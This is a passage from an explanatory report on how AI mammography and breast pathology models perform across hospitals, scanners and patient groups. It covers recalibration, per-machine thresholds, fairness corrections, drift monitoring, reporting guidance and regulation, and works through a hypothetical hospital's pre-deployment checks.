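| Mirai | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Gail | 1.22 | About 0.86 |
| BCSC | 1.38 | About 0.97 |

The Gail and BCSC figures in the last column are calculated from the others, and both fall within the study's range of 0.86 to 0.99 for clinical models. Mirai accurately predicts the total number of cancers but predicts far too many invasive ones, while the two clinical models do well for invasive cancers but predict too few cancers overall. Most of this contrast arises because Mirai was built to predict all cancers, including non-invasive ones, and the Gail and BCSC models were built to predict only invasive ones. Invasive cancers were 70% of the total, so Mirai's figure of 0.96 for all cancers falls to about 0.68 for invasive cancers.

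A hospital that compares a Mirai score with a guideline threshold designed for the Gail model would therefore put too many women in the high-risk group. In the Mayo study, Mirai also overestimated risk in the half of women with the lowest scores. Since the total was nearly right, its predictions for the other half must have been about right or slightly too low.

### Detection models and a very small transfer

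Models that detect existing cancers have also performed poorly at new hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI may not be generalizable to diverse mammography populations* describes a test at the University of California, Los Angeles. The model combined 11 of the best entries from the DREAM challenge, an international competition to detect cancer on mammograms. It performed worse for Latina women and for women who had already had breast cancer. Surgery and radiotherapy leave scars that can hide or imitate a tumour.

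William Hsu and colleagues, who ran the test, suggest underspecification as a possible cause. Training can produce many models that score equally well on data from the original hospitals but behave differently elsewhere, and researchers can't tell from the original data which will fail. They recommend fine-tuning a model on the target population before clinical use. Differences in age, breast density or the share with previous cancer could also explain the results for Latina women.

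In *Deep transfer learning for breast cancer detection in underserved regions*, Obaid, Odeh and colleagues (2026) used the American collection CBIS-DDSM to train a model that outlines a suspicious mass. A second model classifies the outlined area as benign or malignant. This classifier was right for 31 of 34 patients (91%) from a Palestinian hospital, the smallest test group among these studies.

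| | Correct | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 31 of 34 | 91% | 77–97% |
| Malignant (sensitivity) | 21 of 22 | 95% | 78–99% |
| Benign (specificity) | 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |

Obaid and colleagues conclude that their classifier is better than two smaller ones, which had accuracies of 85% and 82%. On 34 patients, that means it classified two or three more people correctly than they did.

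The 34 patients were reportedly chosen at random from 350, but 65% of the 34 had cancer, compared with 34% of the 350. A random draw would produce a difference this large far less than once in 1,000 tries. The higher share of cancers also raises the PPV, which was 91% in the sample but would be about 75% among all 350 patients with the same sensitivity and specificity.

It is not entirely clear whether the 34 patients were new to the classifier. Obaid and colleagues state that they used no Palestinian images for training or validation, but some of their graph captions describe training and validation accuracy on the Palestinian patients, and their list of how they divided the data includes no training set for the classifier. The American images are also scanned film, although the paper calls them digital, so the Palestinian test may have differed in image type as well as in patients.

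The classifier could be tested on all 350 patients, because the hospital already knows which of them had cancer and checking the classifier's answers doesn't require hand-drawn outlines. This would narrow the margin of error on its accuracy to about 3 percentage points either way.

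## Adjusting thresholds and correcting bias

A hospital that finds a performance gap between groups can change the model or how it uses the model's scores. Moving the threshold requires a few weeks of recent scores. Recalibrating requires patients with known outcomes, and retraining requires thousands of images and new tests. A new threshold helps when a model ranks women well but flags too many or too few of them. If the model ranks a group poorly, a new threshold only trades missed cancers against false alarms.

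### A 2016 threshold in 2023

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system live at two London screening services, with 12 sites between them, from late November 2023 to early February 2024. The system processed each woman's mammograms as they arrived, typically within 18 minutes, but its decisions did not affect her care. The analysis covers 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in 73 of them.

The team had chosen a threshold for each service from mammograms taken around 2016, favouring sensitivity over specificity. After about two weeks they compared the system's recall rate with that of the first human readers. They used recall rates because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. The system was recalling two to three times as many women as the readers, so the team raised both thresholds.

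| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold: system | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Old threshold: first readers | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| New threshold: system | 6.7% | 10% |
| New threshold: first readers | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Under the old thresholds, the system flagged about 440 of 3,678 women and the first readers about 175. The team aimed for a system recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first readers' and a predicted arbitration load below 2.5 times the human-only level. After one reset, the system's recall rate was at the 2-point limit in Service 1 but still 5.3 points above the readers' in Service 2.

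Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, human readers who had become more specific, and a higher share of cancers in the weeks after the reset. The higher share of cancers can't explain much, because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer and the excess at service 2 was several times larger. The recall rate also varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data are an unreliable basis for a new threshold.

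The machines are a plausible cause because the same system had already recalled 10.9% of 4,692 women scanned on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of 77,840 women scanned on its older Lorad Selenia, in the study's retrospective phase.

### The same AUC with twice the recalls

The system's per-breast AUC was 0.98 in both the old data and the live run. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed the shift in scores, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

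Suppose healthy women's scores and the scores of women with cancer each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 0 and 2.9 respectively. The threshold is 1.6. Then the hospital buys a scanner whose images raise every score by 0.4.

| Per 1,000 women, 8 with cancer | Old scanner, threshold 1.6 | New scanner, threshold 1.6 | New scanner, threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
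| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Healthy women flagged | 54 | 114 | 54 |
| Cancers flagged | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Share of women flagged | 6.2% | 12.2% | 6.2% |

The new scanner adds 60 false alarms while detecting less than half an additional cancer. Raising the threshold by 0.4 reverses both changes, because the scanner only shifted the scores upward by that amount.

A shared reset works less well if the service still uses both scanners. Suppose half the women go to each, and the service raises its single threshold until it flags 5.5% of healthy women overall. It then flags 3.4% of healthy women on the old scanner and 7.6% on the new one. Sensitivity is 93% on the new scanner and 86% on the old one, where it was 90% before the reset. If the old scanners are mostly in poorer districts, the reset has lowered poorer women's chance of detection.

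### A threshold for each machine

One remedy is to give each type of machine its own threshold, as Mirai needed for the two makes of scanner in Monterrey. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested this on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, using software from iCAD, the company whose system Nguyen and colleagues tested at Duke. The software scores each woman from 0 to 100, and the median was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. According to an iCAD executive, the software was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

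| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 | 130 |
| **One threshold (23):** women flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| **Own threshold** | 37 | 30 | 16 | |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% | 85.4% |

With separate thresholds, the software flagged about 1,300 fewer women. It caught four more cancers on Philips machines and two fewer on Siemens machines. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

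They chose each threshold by the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and so weights the two equally. With about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means accepting roughly 170 false alarms to catch one more cancer. A screening service may want a different ratio, and it should choose that ratio openly.

Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines stayed poor, and that a service might have to stop using the software on such a device. The software caught 27 of the 35 cancers there, and the human readers caught 33. This comparison favours the readers, because most of the cancers were in the data only because the readers had found them. The evidence that the software is worse on Philips than on the other machines is weak. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 84.6% on Philips and 87.7% on Siemens, with widely overlapping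 intervals.

Separate thresholds also make the scores harder to use. A score of 30 counts as suspicious on a Philips image but unremarkable on a Siemens one, and the same radiologist may read both in one session. Blum and colleagues worry that a radiologist who forgets this could dismiss a real finding because the score looks low. They suggest that programmes could instead buy the same machines for every site.

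### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration avoids that confusion by converting the scores themselves, so that 3% means 3% everywhere. The usual method fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × log(p_old / (1 − p_old))

Here p_old is the model's prediction, p_new is the corrected prediction, a is the intercept and b is the slope. If a = 0 and b = 1, p_new equals p_old.

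Adjusting the intercept, a, corrects a model that predicts too many or too few cancers overall. The earlier model moved from a clinic where half the lumps were malignant to one where a tenth were. Setting a = −2.2, the natural logarithm of 1/9, lowers its prediction of 80% to the correct 31%.

The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average. Suppose a model's average prediction is right, but its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. With an intercept of a = −1.56 and a slope of b = 0.6, a prediction of 8% becomes 4.6%, 2% stays at 2%, and 0.5% rises to 0.9%.

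The precision of a hospital's estimates of a and b depends on its number of cancers and hardly at all on its number of healthy women. With n cancers, the 95% interval for the overall level of risk runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. For a risk model with an AUC of about 0.67, the margin for the slope is roughly 1.96/(0.62√n), where 0.62 is the spread of the model's predictions. If a model better separates women who develop cancer from those who don't, a hospital needs fewer cancers to reach the same margin.

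| Local cancers | Uncertainty in overall risk | Uncertainty in slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −24% to +32% | ±0.45 |
| 100 | −18% to +22% | ±0.32 |
| 250 | −12% to +13% | ±0.20 |
| 1,000 | −6% to +6% | ±0.10 |

About 100 cancers are enough for a rough correction of the intercept, and about 250 for a useful estimate of the slope. If 2.4% of women develop cancer within five years, a hospital would have to follow roughly 4,200 women for that long to observe 100 cancers, and roughly 10,400 to observe 250. A hospital with fewer than about 250 cancers should leave the slope at 1. A hospital that wants a separate correction for each ethnic group needs these numbers of cancers in each group.

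A model trained on a research dataset that oversamples cancer patients will have an intercept that is far too high unless the analyst weights the healthy women back up to their share of the population.

Recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change the order in which a model ranks women, so it can't improve a weak ranking such as Mirai's on the IMS machines in Monterrey. It can make one threshold mean the same thing at different sites, and Kelly and colleagues suggest testing whether an added calibration step would do this for Google's system.

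### A threshold for each group of women

Thresholds can also differ by age, ethnicity or any other feature. In the earlier example of two groups whose scores differed by 10 points, a threshold of 50 in group A and 60 in group B fully corrects for the difference, giving both groups a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%.

Bias is harder to correct when the model is worse at ranking women by risk in one group. Suppose the AUC is 0.98 in group 1 and 0.95 in group 2, and the scores follow bell curves as before. Separate thresholds can bring sensitivity to 90% in both groups, but the false positive rate will then be 5% in group 1 and 15% in group 2.

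Hardt and colleagues' method can equalise both error rates, but only by making predictions less accurate for group 1. The service would raise group 1's threshold slightly and then flag at random about 11% of the women in that group who fell below it, so that group 1 too had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%. A screening service would be very unlikely to recall healthy women at random.

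Still, group thresholds have practical advantages. A hospital can set them without access to a commercial model's internals, see exactly what they do, and reverse them the next day. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, gave women aged 80 and over their own threshold in a model trained on Emory's EMBED images. Sensitivity rose by 4.71% and specificity fell by 0.41%. If both are percentage points, the model flagged about 22 more of the 476 suspicious images in that age group and about 39 more of the 9,488 normal ones. That is a good trade-off, but the group's sensitivity stayed well below the model's average of 68%. Images were labeled "suspicious" based on a radiologist's rating, whether or not a biopsy later found cancer.

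Setting different thresholds by ethnicity raises legal objections. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids a service to treat someone less favourably because of race, although it allows different treatment by age if the service can justify it. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex and age in federally funded health programmes. A woman could complain under either law if she was not recalled but would have been with the same score in another ethnic group. The service could answer that a single threshold gave one group a lower chance of detection, which may also be discrimination. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these arguments.

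The ethical objection to separate thresholds for different ethnic groups is that two women with the same score deserve the same decision. The strength of this objection depends on calibration. If a score of 3% corresponds to a true risk of 3% in one group and 4.5% in the other, a shared threshold treats women with equal risk differently, and separate thresholds correct this. If the score is well calibrated in both groups, separate thresholds mean recalling some women at a lower risk than others because of their ethnicity. The objection is then much stronger, and overriding it requires another reason, such as equalising sensitivity.

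An adjustment by race can do harm for a long time if nobody keeps checking that it still helps. For years, American laboratories used a formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, which could delay their referral for a transplant. In 2021, a national task force recommended removing race from the calculation.

Ethnicity is also a poor basis for a threshold when the records are incomplete. A service would have to decide which threshold applies to a woman of mixed ethnicity, or to the 5% to 10% of women whose ethnicity was not specified at the two London centres in the arbitration study. Breast density, age and the make of machine are easier to defend because they are often closer to the cause of the errors, and the service can read them from the image file or the appointment record.

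### What happened on 1,000 biopsies

Researchers have tested few of these corrections on medical data, according to *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*. In *Challenges in Reducing Bias Using Post-Processing Fairness for Breast Cancer Stage Classification*, Soltan and Washington (2024) used slides from 1,000 biopsies of 842 patients, with over 70% of the data from White patients, and trained models to tell stage 0 breast cancer from stages III and IV. Most of the models classified slides from White patients more accurately. For ResNet18, a standard image network, accuracy was 71% for White patients and 55% for other patients.

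They then adjusted each model's outputs by group, using Hardt and colleagues' approach, but saw no consistent improvement, and some results got worse. The ResNet50 network initially had nearly equal sensitivity for both groups (53% and 54%). After an adjustment meant to equalise it, sensitivity was 67% for White patients and 59% for the others, whose false positive rate had risen from 54% to 96%.

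The study is too small to show whether the method works. The test set for this task had 41 biopsies, only 9 of them from non-White patients. Soltan and Washington drew 50 random halves of this test set and ran significance tests across the halves, which counts the same 9 biopsies as new evidence each time. Even so, the false positive rate differed significantly in only two of the eight models they list, not in most of them, as they write.

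Some of the reported figures also conflict. Before adjustment, ResNet50's sensitivity and false positive rate for White patients are both 53.33%, which is no better than guessing. With those rates, accuracy can't exceed 53.33%, but the reported accuracy is 67%. Soltan and Washington describe their work as preliminary, and 9 biopsies are too few to support their broader remark that such methods don't seem to work on medical images.

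### Retraining the model

The simplest way to change the model itself is reweighting, which makes each example from a small group count for more during training. Ordinary training kept the earlier adjustment that cut the larger group's error by 1 point and raised the smaller group's by 15. If the weights make both groups count equally, that adjustment raises the average error by 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 1 = 7 points, so training no longer makes it.

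Reweighting adds no information, though. If a group has 20 cancers, counting each one ten times can lead the model to memorise those 20. The Mass General Brigham researchers gained little from reweighting but had more success with foundation models, which learn general features from large numbers of unlabelled images before being trained on a particular task. HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI* describes the tests, which used slides from 4,300 patients.

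A fairness penalty changes what training aims for. The model minimises

average error + c × gap between groups

where c sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. In the MAMA-MIA competition for breast MRI models, a team called AIH-MAMA used a version of this. Its method searched for groups in which the model did badly and gave their scans more weight in training, so the finished model doesn't need to know a woman's group. All the teams trained on American patients, and Garrucho and colleagues tested their models on patients from Spain, Poland and Lithuania.

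AIH-MAMA came fifth of 21 in outlining tumours. Its consistency score was 0.953 (1 would mean no gap between groups), compared with 0.937 for the organisers' baseline. The winning team also scored 0.953 without using a fairness penalty, and its outlines were more accurate (a Dice score of 0.74 against 0.69). Its network was also far larger, with 384 million parameters against AIH-MAMA's 5 million. The results therefore can't show what the penalty contributed, though they do show that a model can become more consistent simply by becoming more accurate.

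Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on local patients. Kundu and colleagues took a model that had won a 2022 mammogram competition, froze the layers that detect edges and textures, and retrained only the last stage, about 15 million of the model's 50 million parameters, on EMBED. Freezing most of a model lets it adapt to a smaller dataset. The adapted model reached an AUC of 0.945 on EMBED, but they give no score for the original model on the same images, so the gain is unknown.

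Fine-tuning may make the model worse for women from groups that are rare at the new hospital, and the model will learn any errors in the local records. Earlier test results no longer apply to the fine-tuned model. Few hospitals can fine-tune a commercial product, because the company controls it.

In federated learning, which the seven-centre consortium used for its risk model, a central computer sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns the changed numbers, and the computer averages them:

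new model = sum over hospitals of (hospital's patients / all patients) × hospital's model

Then the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. This can include women whose records cannot legally leave the country. As in ordinary training, however, a hospital with 5,000 of 100,000 patients has 5% of the influence on the average, so the model can still perform poorly for its patients unless the developers give that hospital more weight. The returned numbers can also reveal something about individual patients, so some projects encrypt them. Hospitals without digital records or suitable computers can't take part.

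### When a gap closes because everyone does worse

Levelling down means closing a gap by worsening results for the better-served group. It scores as well as a real improvement on a measure of the gap alone.

The most extreme example comes from the three-class staging task in Soltan and Washington's biopsy study. Before adjustment, the ConvNeXt network recognised 50% of stage III and IV slides from non-White patients and 45% of those from White patients. After adjustment, it recognised 0.7% in both groups, which removed the gap but left the model almost unable to find advanced cancer.

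MAMA-MIA's second task, predicting which tumours chemotherapy would eliminate, shows how a scoring rule can reward such a model. The organisers gave accuracy and fairness equal weight:

score = 0.5 × balanced accuracy + 0.5 × (1 − gap)

A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is what guessing achieves. The gap adds the largest differences in sensitivity and in false positive rate between groups.

| Entry | Balanced accuracy | Gap | Score | Rank |
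|---|---|---|---|---|
| pimed-lab | 0.496 | 0.115 | 0.691 | 1 |
| Random guesses | 0.504 | 0.218 | 0.643 | 4 |
| PM | 0.558 | 0.387 | 0.586 | 13 |

The winning model identified 1% of the women whose tumours disappeared. It treated nearly all women alike because it predicted that treatment would fail for nearly all of them. PM's model was the only one significantly better than chance and would have come first on accuracy alone. Garrucho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future competitions require a minimum accuracy before fairness counts.

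A fall in one group's sensitivity isn't levelling down if someone gains from it, and a higher threshold can spare healthy women in that group a false alarm. In the biopsy example, false positives for stages III and IV fell from 27% and 22% to 3%, but only because the model had almost stopped predicting those stages. Developers can guard against this by reporting each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after a correction, and by judging the correction on the worst-served group's results instead of the gap between groups.

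### Fairness that stays at home

A correction that works on one hospital's patients may not work on another's. The best evidence comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, an earlier version of the study that linked demographic information in a model's features to larger gaps. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models, covering four diagnoses, on one American collection and tested them on that collection and others. Some models used reweighting, and others used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the model's features while the model is trained to make that prediction fail.

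The corrections worked on data from the same source as the training data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best corrected models nearly closed this gap with a similar AUC. However, among models that classify X-rays as normal or abnormal, those with smaller error gaps between groups tended to have larger calibration gaps (the correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). Kleinberg and colleagues' proof gives reason to expect some conflict of this kind.

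Yang and colleagues then compared each model's fairness on data from its training source with its fairness on outside data, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient feature. Models with a high AUC on the training source reliably had a high AUC on outside data. For fairness, the correlation was strong in some combinations, such as 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but it was weakly positive in three and negative in five. Where it was negative, the models that were fairest on the training source tended to be less fair on outside data.

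Moving a model to new data can hurt one group more than another. On one model's original data, the rates at which it wrongly classified men and women as healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On another American dataset, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. A correction fitted to the original data can't account for this change.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing models whose features contain the least demographic information on data from the training source, because these models were often the fairest on data from other sources. The advice is reasonable but untested for mammograms. Age and breast density are closely linked, so removing all information about age from a mammogram model could also remove useful information.

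### Watching for drift

Any of these corrections can go out of date, as the London threshold did. Control charts, which factories use to catch a machine going out of adjustment, can warn a service. Kundu and colleagues used a type called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls until they matter. For a falling sensitivity the chart tracks

S_i = min(0, S_(i−1) + m_i − μ + k)

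where m_i is the sensitivity in batch i, μ is the normal sensitivity and k is a small allowance for chance. The chart raises an alert when S falls below −h, with h set at four standard deviations.

Suppose μ is 0.68, the standard deviation is 0.03 and k is 0.01, so the limit is −0.12. Three batches have sensitivities of 0.64, 0.62 and 0.61. S falls to −0.03, then −0.08, then −0.14, so the third batch triggers the alert. A rule that flags only single batches at least three standard deviations below μ would miss all three.

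Kundu and colleagues simulated 200 batches of 1,000 images and changed the mix of patients halfway through. The chart detected the change quickly, with few false alerts. However, the change was very large and far faster than a shift in a real population. They raised the share of images from women aged 80 and over, normally about 5%, by 30 percentage points, and did the same for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, normally under 1%.

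Their chart also tracked sensitivity across the whole batch, which fell because the batch contained more women for whom the model already worked poorly, even if it was no worse for any group. A service needs a chart for each group to distinguish a change in the mix of patients from a decline within one group. If the group charts stay flat while the overall one falls, the mix of patients has changed, and the old gap now affects more women. If one group's chart falls, something has changed for that group, such as its scanner.

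Charts for each group are limited by the small number of cancers. The table shows how long a service that screens 25,000 women a year and finds 8 cancers per 1,000 would need to have an 80% chance of detecting each change from a known normal level.

| Change | Data needed | Whole service | A group with 10% of the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women flagged rises from 5% to 10% | 185 women | 3 days | 4 weeks |
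| Sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% | 113 cancers | 7 months | Over 5 years |

Real data would take longer, because recall rates vary from week to week by more than chance. Sensitivity would take longer still to measure, because cancers that both the model and the readers missed may not be found until the next screen three years later. In the London run, Kelly and colleagues had too few cancers from two months at two services to compare groups conclusively.

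Recall rate is therefore the practical early warning, but it would not reveal a model that flags the usual number of women and picks the wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues recommend central oversight, better recording of ethnicity, and tracking several measures over different periods, with rolling windows long enough to collect sufficient cases. A national programme that combined 20 services of this size would collect 113 cancers from the smaller group in about 15 weeks, although identifying missed cancers would still take years.

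## Checks recommended before use in a new population

Control charts can catch a problem only after a hospital starts using a model. Four sets of international guidance cover what researchers, companies and hospitals should check before then. All four were finalized between April 2024 and March 2025, after expert panels voted on the wording over several rounds.

### What the guidance asks for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. Under one of its 27 items, they should report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for every sociodemographic group. Reporting this honestly would show if a dataset misses more of one group's interval cancers. Under another item, they should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, which the paper on the Dhaka classifier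 doesn't do.

The checklist covers only reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging quality. A paper can satisfy every item and still describe a model that performs badly for one group. For the fairness item, researchers are asked to describe any approaches they used, so they can satisfy it by reporting that they used none. They also decide which subgroups are key.

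*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides the tool for judging quality. It has 34 questions, 16 on how developers built a model and 18 on how researchers tested it. The assessor then rates how likely the reported performance is to be wrong and whether the study fits the intended patients. One question is whether doctors would have the model's inputs when they use it. The Calabar models would fail this question because they used data on whether the cancer had spread. Moons and colleagues say they built fairness into the questions throughout, but none of the 34 is directly about results by group. The tool requires only that the sample size be "reasonable".

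The STANDING Together recommendations on health datasets appear in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 18 are for people who compile datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Compilers should describe the groups in the data, name any expected group that is missing, and give the share of patients recorded as "unknown" or "other". The recommendations set no minimum numbers, so a dataset without a single Black woman can meet the recommendation on groups if its documentation reports and explains the absence.

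*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) recommends 30 practices covering the whole life of a medical AI tool. The BMJ published the final version in February 2025. This guidance is the most extensive on local testing. Developers should test a tool on outside data, and each site should then check that it works on its own patients. If performance drops, the site should recalibrate the model and test it again.

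Lekadir and colleagues' fairness principle is hard to apply because it calls for the same performance in every group, which no imperfect model can achieve on all measures when cancer rates differ. They mention equal sensitivity, equalized odds and statistical parity (also called demographic parity) without choosing among them.

| Question | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | STANDING Together | FUTURE-AI |
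|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data? | Describe how representative the data are; compare test patients with training patients | Did exclusions leave a representative dataset? | List the groups present and missing | Collect age, ethnicity and other attributes |
| Are records equally good for every group? | Say whether outcome assessment was consistent | Did researchers assess outcomes similarly for everyone? | Describe differences in missing data and measurement | Identify bias from labels, machines and sites |
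| How well does the model do in each group? | Give results with intervals for key subgroups | No separate question | Data users should look for bias across groups | Measure bias, correct it and report what remains |
| Does it work locally? | Describe any recalibration for a group or setting | Do the patients match the intended use? | Describe changes in patients and machines over time | Test at each site |

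None of the four gives a number of cancers or a largest acceptable gap, so a hospital has to set both itself.

### What the law requires

*The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* notes that by 2023 the American and British device regulators and the European Parliament had all formally recognised algorithmic bias. Their rules differ on who must act.

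In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that finds and assesses suspicious areas on mammograms. Under 21 CFR 892.2090, a company must test this software on data that represent the typical patients. The data must include enough cases from important subsets to estimate performance in each with a confidence interval. The regulation's examples include subsets defined by other diseases and by how the image was taken, but not by race. In January 2025 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance recommending that companies also report results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Clearance is based on the company's own test patients, who may differ from a hospital's.

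In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids federally funded providers to discriminate through the decision tools they use in patient care, including AI. From 1 May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty to find such tools may not cover a model whose only inputs are mammograms, although models can recognise race from mammograms, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

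Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on, and suited to the place of use. It also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it as a medical device.

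Under the Act as passed, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet bind makers of breast cancer software in December 2026, although the EU's older medical device rules do.

In Britain, software that reads mammograms needs approval as a medical device. Under the Equality Act's public sector duty, NHS bodies must consider how a new tool affects different ethnic and age groups. They must also assess the clinical risks of health software before using it. Changes to the screening programme normally depend on advice from the UK National Screening Committee, which looks for evidence from trials such as EDITH.

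EDITH can test whether a model is safe for British women on average, but it could detect only large differences within a single small group. If its 660,000 women divide equally between the three arms, each arm will have 220,000. An ethnic group with 5% of the women would have 11,000 per arm, with about 99 cancers found at screening and 33 interval cancers at the usual English rates. Even if the group had identical interval cancer rates in two arms, the trial could not rule out a true rise of about 60%. For all women together, it could rule out a rise of more than about 11%.

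None of these laws sets a maximum gap between groups. Several are under revision, so a hospital should read the current text before relying on one.

### How often researchers make these checks

Recent reviews suggest that most published studies skip at least one basic check. Of the 51 breast slide studies that Dunenova and colleagues reviewed, 25 tested a model on outside patients, 19 reported fairness or subgroup results, and only one reported calibration. Nine of the 51 used the same American collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, so some of the studies share patients.

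Dunenova and colleagues rated all 51 studies at high risk of bias. Their scoring made this nearly automatic, because one unfavourable answer in one area was enough, and a study without calibration probably already had one. They also scored the studies against TRIPOD+AI, but their item numbers don't match the published checklist. They describe item 6c as the definition of the outcome and item 24 as limitations, while in Collins and colleagues' checklist 6c covers treatments and limitations are item 26. This makes Dunenova and colleagues' rates for individual items hard to use.

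Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies and found that three dealt with fairness between groups, even though they included only studies with some element of responsible AI, such as explanation, privacy or fairness. Four of the 24 concerned breast imaging. The reviewers had serious concerns about all four and rated fairness and privacy "unclear" in each. One of the four had reported 99.24% accuracy on MIAS, a British collection of film mammograms from 161 patients.

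Fairness reporting is also poor for language models that read breast pathology reports. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* covers nine studies of these models. One fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not report one.

Commercial products have similar gaps. Ojukwu and colleagues list reviews from 2023 and 2024 that found many FDA-authorised tools lacked data on the race and ethnicity of their test patients.

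These reviews cover slides, text and medical images in general, so none gives a rate for mammogram software alone. The large tests at Emory, in ARIES and in the NHS all reported results by group, which suggests that mammogram research does better than average. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a common scoring system, which should make counts from different fields easier to compare.

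### Before the model runs

Published evidence is often thin, so a hospital usually has to make the checks itself. "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" argues that testing a model in one place and period doesn't settle how it will perform in another.

A hypothetical hospital screens 12,000 women a year and invites each woman every three years. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration. The hospital wants to buy a model that a company trained in another country.

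The first step is to record which women the model will be used for and what it will decide. Here, the women are aged 40 to 69 without symptoms, and the model would replace the second reader of their mammograms, so the second reader is the right comparison. A good result would not justify using the model for women with a lump, or letting it dismiss mammograms that no human has read.

The hospital then compares its own women with the training data, using documents from the company.

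| | Training data | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 to 69 | 40 to 69 |
| Dense breasts (grades C and D) | 35% | 55% |
| Machines | Makes X and Y | Make X at the main site, make Z in a mobile unit |
| Women with cancer | 50% | 1% |
| Ethnicity | Not recorded | Group 1: 84%, group 2: 13%, group 3: 3% |

Each difference suggests something to test. With more dense breasts, the model is likely to miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. The high share of cancers in the training data is likely to make its probabilities too high. The company has no images from make Z, so the hospital plans a separate analysis of the mobile unit. If the company refused to supply the table's middle column, the hospital should count that against the product, because Alderman and colleagues recommend treating missing information about a dataset as a limitation.

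Before anyone sees a result, the hospital writes down what would stop it from using the model:

- Compared with the second reader, the model's sensitivity must not be more than 5 points lower. The whole confidence interval has to lie above that limit.
- The model's false positive rate must not be more than 2 points above the second reader's in any group or on any machine.
- If the model fails on some mammograms, the human second reader stays for those mammograms.
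- If a group has too few cancers to judge, the hospital records the result as unknown, and does not count it as a pass.

The order of the checks matters because a team that has already seen a good overall result and paid for the software is likely to excuse a bad result in a small group.

### The silent run

Fahad and colleagues recommend a silent run before deployment, in which the model processes real mammograms but nobody uses its results. The hypothetical hospital runs the model on three years of old mammograms from 36,000 women. The hospital uses biopsy results and the regional cancer registry to identify all 360 cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next invitation.

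| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30,240 | 4,680 | 1,080 |
| Cancers | 302 | 47 | 11 |
| Model's sensitivity (95% interval) | 75% (70–80) | 66% (52–78) | 73% (43–90) |
| Second reader's sensitivity | 73% | 70% | 73% |
| Model's false positive rate (95% interval) | 6.0% (5.7–6.3) | 9.0% (8.2–9.9) | 7.0% (5.6–8.7) |
| Second reader's false positive rate | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
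| Observed/expected cancers (95% interval) | 0.72 (0.64–0.80) | 0.49 (0.37–0.66) | 0.69 (0.38–1.24) |

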